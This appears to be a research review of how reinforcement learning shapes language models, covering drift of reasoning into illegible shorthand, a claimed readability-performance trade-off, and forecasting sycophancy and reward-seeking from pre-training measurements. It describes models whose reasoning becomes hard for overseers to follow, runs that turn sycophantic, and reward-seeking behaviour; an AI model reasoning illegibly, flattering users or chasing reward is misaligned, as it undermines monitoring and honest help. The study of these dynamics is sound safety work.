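drift = average over prompts of Σ P(z, a) log[P(z, a)/π(z, a)],

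where P is the distribution of human responses, z is the reasoning and a is the answer.

RLVR provably allows unlimited drift. Suppose a model can reason in plain English or in a private shorthand, and either leads to the right answer 90% of the time. Every split between the two then earns the same average reward. If people always write in English, the split adds log(1/share) to the drift, where share is the fraction of the model's responses that are in English. That adds 4.6 when English falls to 1% of responses and 13.8 when it falls to one in a million. SFT doesn't allow unlimited drift, because its loss rises steeply when the model gives too little probability to the texts in a fixed dataset.

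The proof shows that a reward can permit drift, but Sullivan and Koller stress that RLVR need not cause it in practice. They expect drift mainly when a model must find new behaviour. RL's Razor suggests that if existing habits already solve the task, training will strengthen them and leave the language mostly unchanged.

To test this, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, with five RL runs and five SFT runs per model. They then cut off each trained model's reasoning at ten points. Three other models were given only the partial reasoning, without the question, and had to predict the answer the trained model would give. The last column of the table summarizes how much easier the RL models' reasoning was to follow than the SFT models', with negative numbers meaning it was harder.

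| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After SFT | Legibility, RL minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The accuracy before training counts a response as correct if either its first or its last answer was right. After answering, the untrained models went on to write and answer new questions. Learning to stop accounted for about two thirds of Qwen's gain from RL. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and they were the only models whose reasoning became harder to follow under RL than under SFT. The differences remained when Sullivan and Koller compared RL and SFT versions with similar accuracy.

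For both Llama and Gemma, models from separate RL runs also became harder for one another to follow than models from separate SFT runs did. The RL runs seem to have diverged, even though they started from the same model and used the same problems.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from one dataset and three models that differ in many ways besides how well they could already do the task. The task was also within the base models' coverage. If Llama answered a question correctly in 8% of attempts, 64 attempts would include a success 99.5% of the time. So the study links drift to tasks a model usually fails, not to tasks it can't do at all.

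Drift can also appear after a model has mastered a task. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem, it began producing gibberish long after it had learned to answer correctly. Clear and garbled solutions earned the same reward as long as both ended in the right number.

Sullivan and Koller's most worrying theorem is that any cap on drift also lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They infer that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. That doesn't follow, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time. A model that reasons exactly as they do, and so is just as readable, has a drift of about 1.1 if it is wrong only once in a million attempts, and infinite drift if it is never wrong.

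They anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model gave right answers after the same faulty reasoning that people write, its words must have changed meaning. But a model could also replace the faulty reasoning with correct reasoning in ordinary language. They did not test this theorem experimentally.

Some separate evidence points to a trade-off between readability and performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and an incentive to keep to one language made the reasoning more readable but lowered the model's performance. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which removing the illegible parts of frontier models' reasoning considerably reduced performance, so those parts apparently helped the models.

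### When starting habits predict the trained model

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes attempts to forecast traits from measurements taken before RL. A behaviour's starting rate was informative on its own, but some behaviours became far more or less common during training. Beam's developers got better predictions by combining the starting rate with the behaviour's average advantage, which is how far above or below the group average the rewards for responses showing that behaviour fall. Behaviours became more common if their average advantage was positive, became less common if it was negative, and stayed at about their starting rate if it was near zero.

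The developers fitted the forecast's one constant, the speed of learning, to a single run. With that constant and only measurements from before training, their equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. This goes further than the Price equation, which needs the probabilities after each update. However, predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting a final rate, and a behaviour's advantage can change as the rest of the policy changes.

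The starting rate also affects how long a trait takes to spread. In a simple model with one adjustable parameter that sets the odds of a trait and a constant reward advantage, a rare trait spreads at a speed proportional to the square of its current frequency. Going from 0.1% to 10% then takes 11 times as long as going from 1% to 10%. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, can shorten this time. Early in a run, the trait's frequency hardly changes, so the starting model seems to predict the trained model's behavior very well, but the trait can become common given enough steps. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also uses a simple model to study how the starting point shapes RL, and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics".

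Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features instead of sycophancy while training Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K for 20 steps. They trained only layers after the one they measured, so the transmission term was zero. At the start, they chose five features that correlated positively with reward, five that correlated negatively and five that hardly correlated at all. The first group generally became more active and the second less active, but these changes levelled off after about three to five steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. The initial correlation predicted the direction of the early change, but not its size or what the model learned afterwards.

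Chance also limits how well training outcomes can be predicted. In the hint experiment with 75% correct hints, three runs had the same starting model and reward rule, but two became sycophantic and one did not. No measurement of the starting model could have predicted which runs would become sycophantic.

A model's starting habits therefore best predict the result of training for traits that have little effect on reward, and for short runs on tasks the model can already do in its usual way. They predict it least well when a rare trait raises the reward and the run is long enough for the model to sample that trait often. They are also a poor guide to properties that the reward doesn't constrain, such as the wording of the reasoning, once a task requires the model to go beyond what it usually does.

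The range of training tasks may matter as much as the length of the run. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to earn reward, with behaviours that earn it without such reasoning. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. Each time its starting probability falls tenfold, the diversity needed for it to dominate rises by a roughly constant factor. This is probably because a habit useful in every task is reinforced by all of them, while a specialized habit is reinforced by only a few. The result depends on the toy model's assumptions and remains a hypothesis about real language models.
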